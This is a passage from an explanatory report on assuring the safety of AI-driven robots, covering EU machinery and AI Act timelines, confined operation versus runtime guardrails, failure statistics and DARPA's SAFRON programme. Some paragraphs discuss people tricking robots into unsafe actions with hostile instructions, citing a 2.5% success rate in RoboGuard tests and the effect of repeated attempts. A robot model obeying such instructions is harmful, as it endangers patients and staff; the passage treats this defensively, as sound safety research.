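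A machine with an AI-based anti-collision device could previously fall under both the AI Act and the European Union's machinery regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

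The start date is still 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reported that industry representatives wanted to delay some requirements on tampering and software logs until December 2027 because a supporting technical standard was late. The July amendments contain no such delay, and a later paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly gives the same January date.

### Confined domains or rules made during operation

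The inventory does not settle how much a designer should try to specify in advance. One view is that robots should work only where people can specify everything relevant and check the assumptions, as in a fenced cell. If something goes wrong there, investigators can compare the event with a written list. Confinement has also worked well in practice, since Waymo's most reliable remedy was to withdraw from difficult roads.

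Its supporters can add that statistics are weak evidence about rare events. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than 1% of fire drills, a hospital would need about 300 drills without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. At four drills a year, that would take 75 years. Seventy-five hospitals could collect the data in one year, but their corridors, alarms and staff would differ. Staged drills are quicker, but people who know they are testing a robot may make more room for it.

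Opponents who can try repeatedly weaken the statistical case further. Suppose a hostile instruction succeeds 2.5% of the time, about the rate in one of the RoboGuard tests. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A robot that locks itself after three failed attempts reduces this chance to about 7%. The error rate is therefore informative only together with a limit on attempts, which belongs in the threat model.

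The opposing view is that full specification is impossible in most places where robots would be useful, including hospitals. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) calls for layered, context-aware guardrails because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for* (2026) also supports separate safety modules for robots built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that let robots recognise objects they were never specifically trained on. CORE's comparison with rules written beforehand showed that fixed rules also produce errors, even if nobody measures how often.

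Some public funding now supports this second approach. DARPA, the US defence research agency, invited proposals until January 2025 for *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, which concerns robots that take instructions in ordinary language and work in unstructured places. DARPA describes existing assurance methods as inadequate for these robots. Researchers may offer probabilistic guarantees, but they must state their assumptions about the model, the robot and its surroundings. They must also explain which behaviours they can assure and how these relate to an operator's instructions.

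DARPA also accepts negative results, such as a proof that every robot of a certain type will misbehave in response to some short instruction. Such a proof would strengthen the case for confinement. The awards are small, at $100,000 to $300,000 for up to a year's work, so SAFRON indicates what one funder wants researchers to explore, not what the US military would accept in a robot it buys. SAFRON helped fund RoboGuard and CORE, and DARPA lists the programme as still under way.

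A hospital can use different approaches for different parts of the robot's behavior. Alarms, drawer locks and stop buttons are few, important and easy to sense, so people can write rules for them in advance and verify those rules. Wet floors, spilled drinks and visitors' luggage vary too much for that, but mistakes about them are usually less serious and happen often enough to measure. The difficult cases, such as a gas leak or a violent patient, are rare, dangerous and impossible to list in full. Neither proof nor local statistics offers much assurance in these cases, so the hospital has to rely on a slow, light robot that staff can push out of the way.
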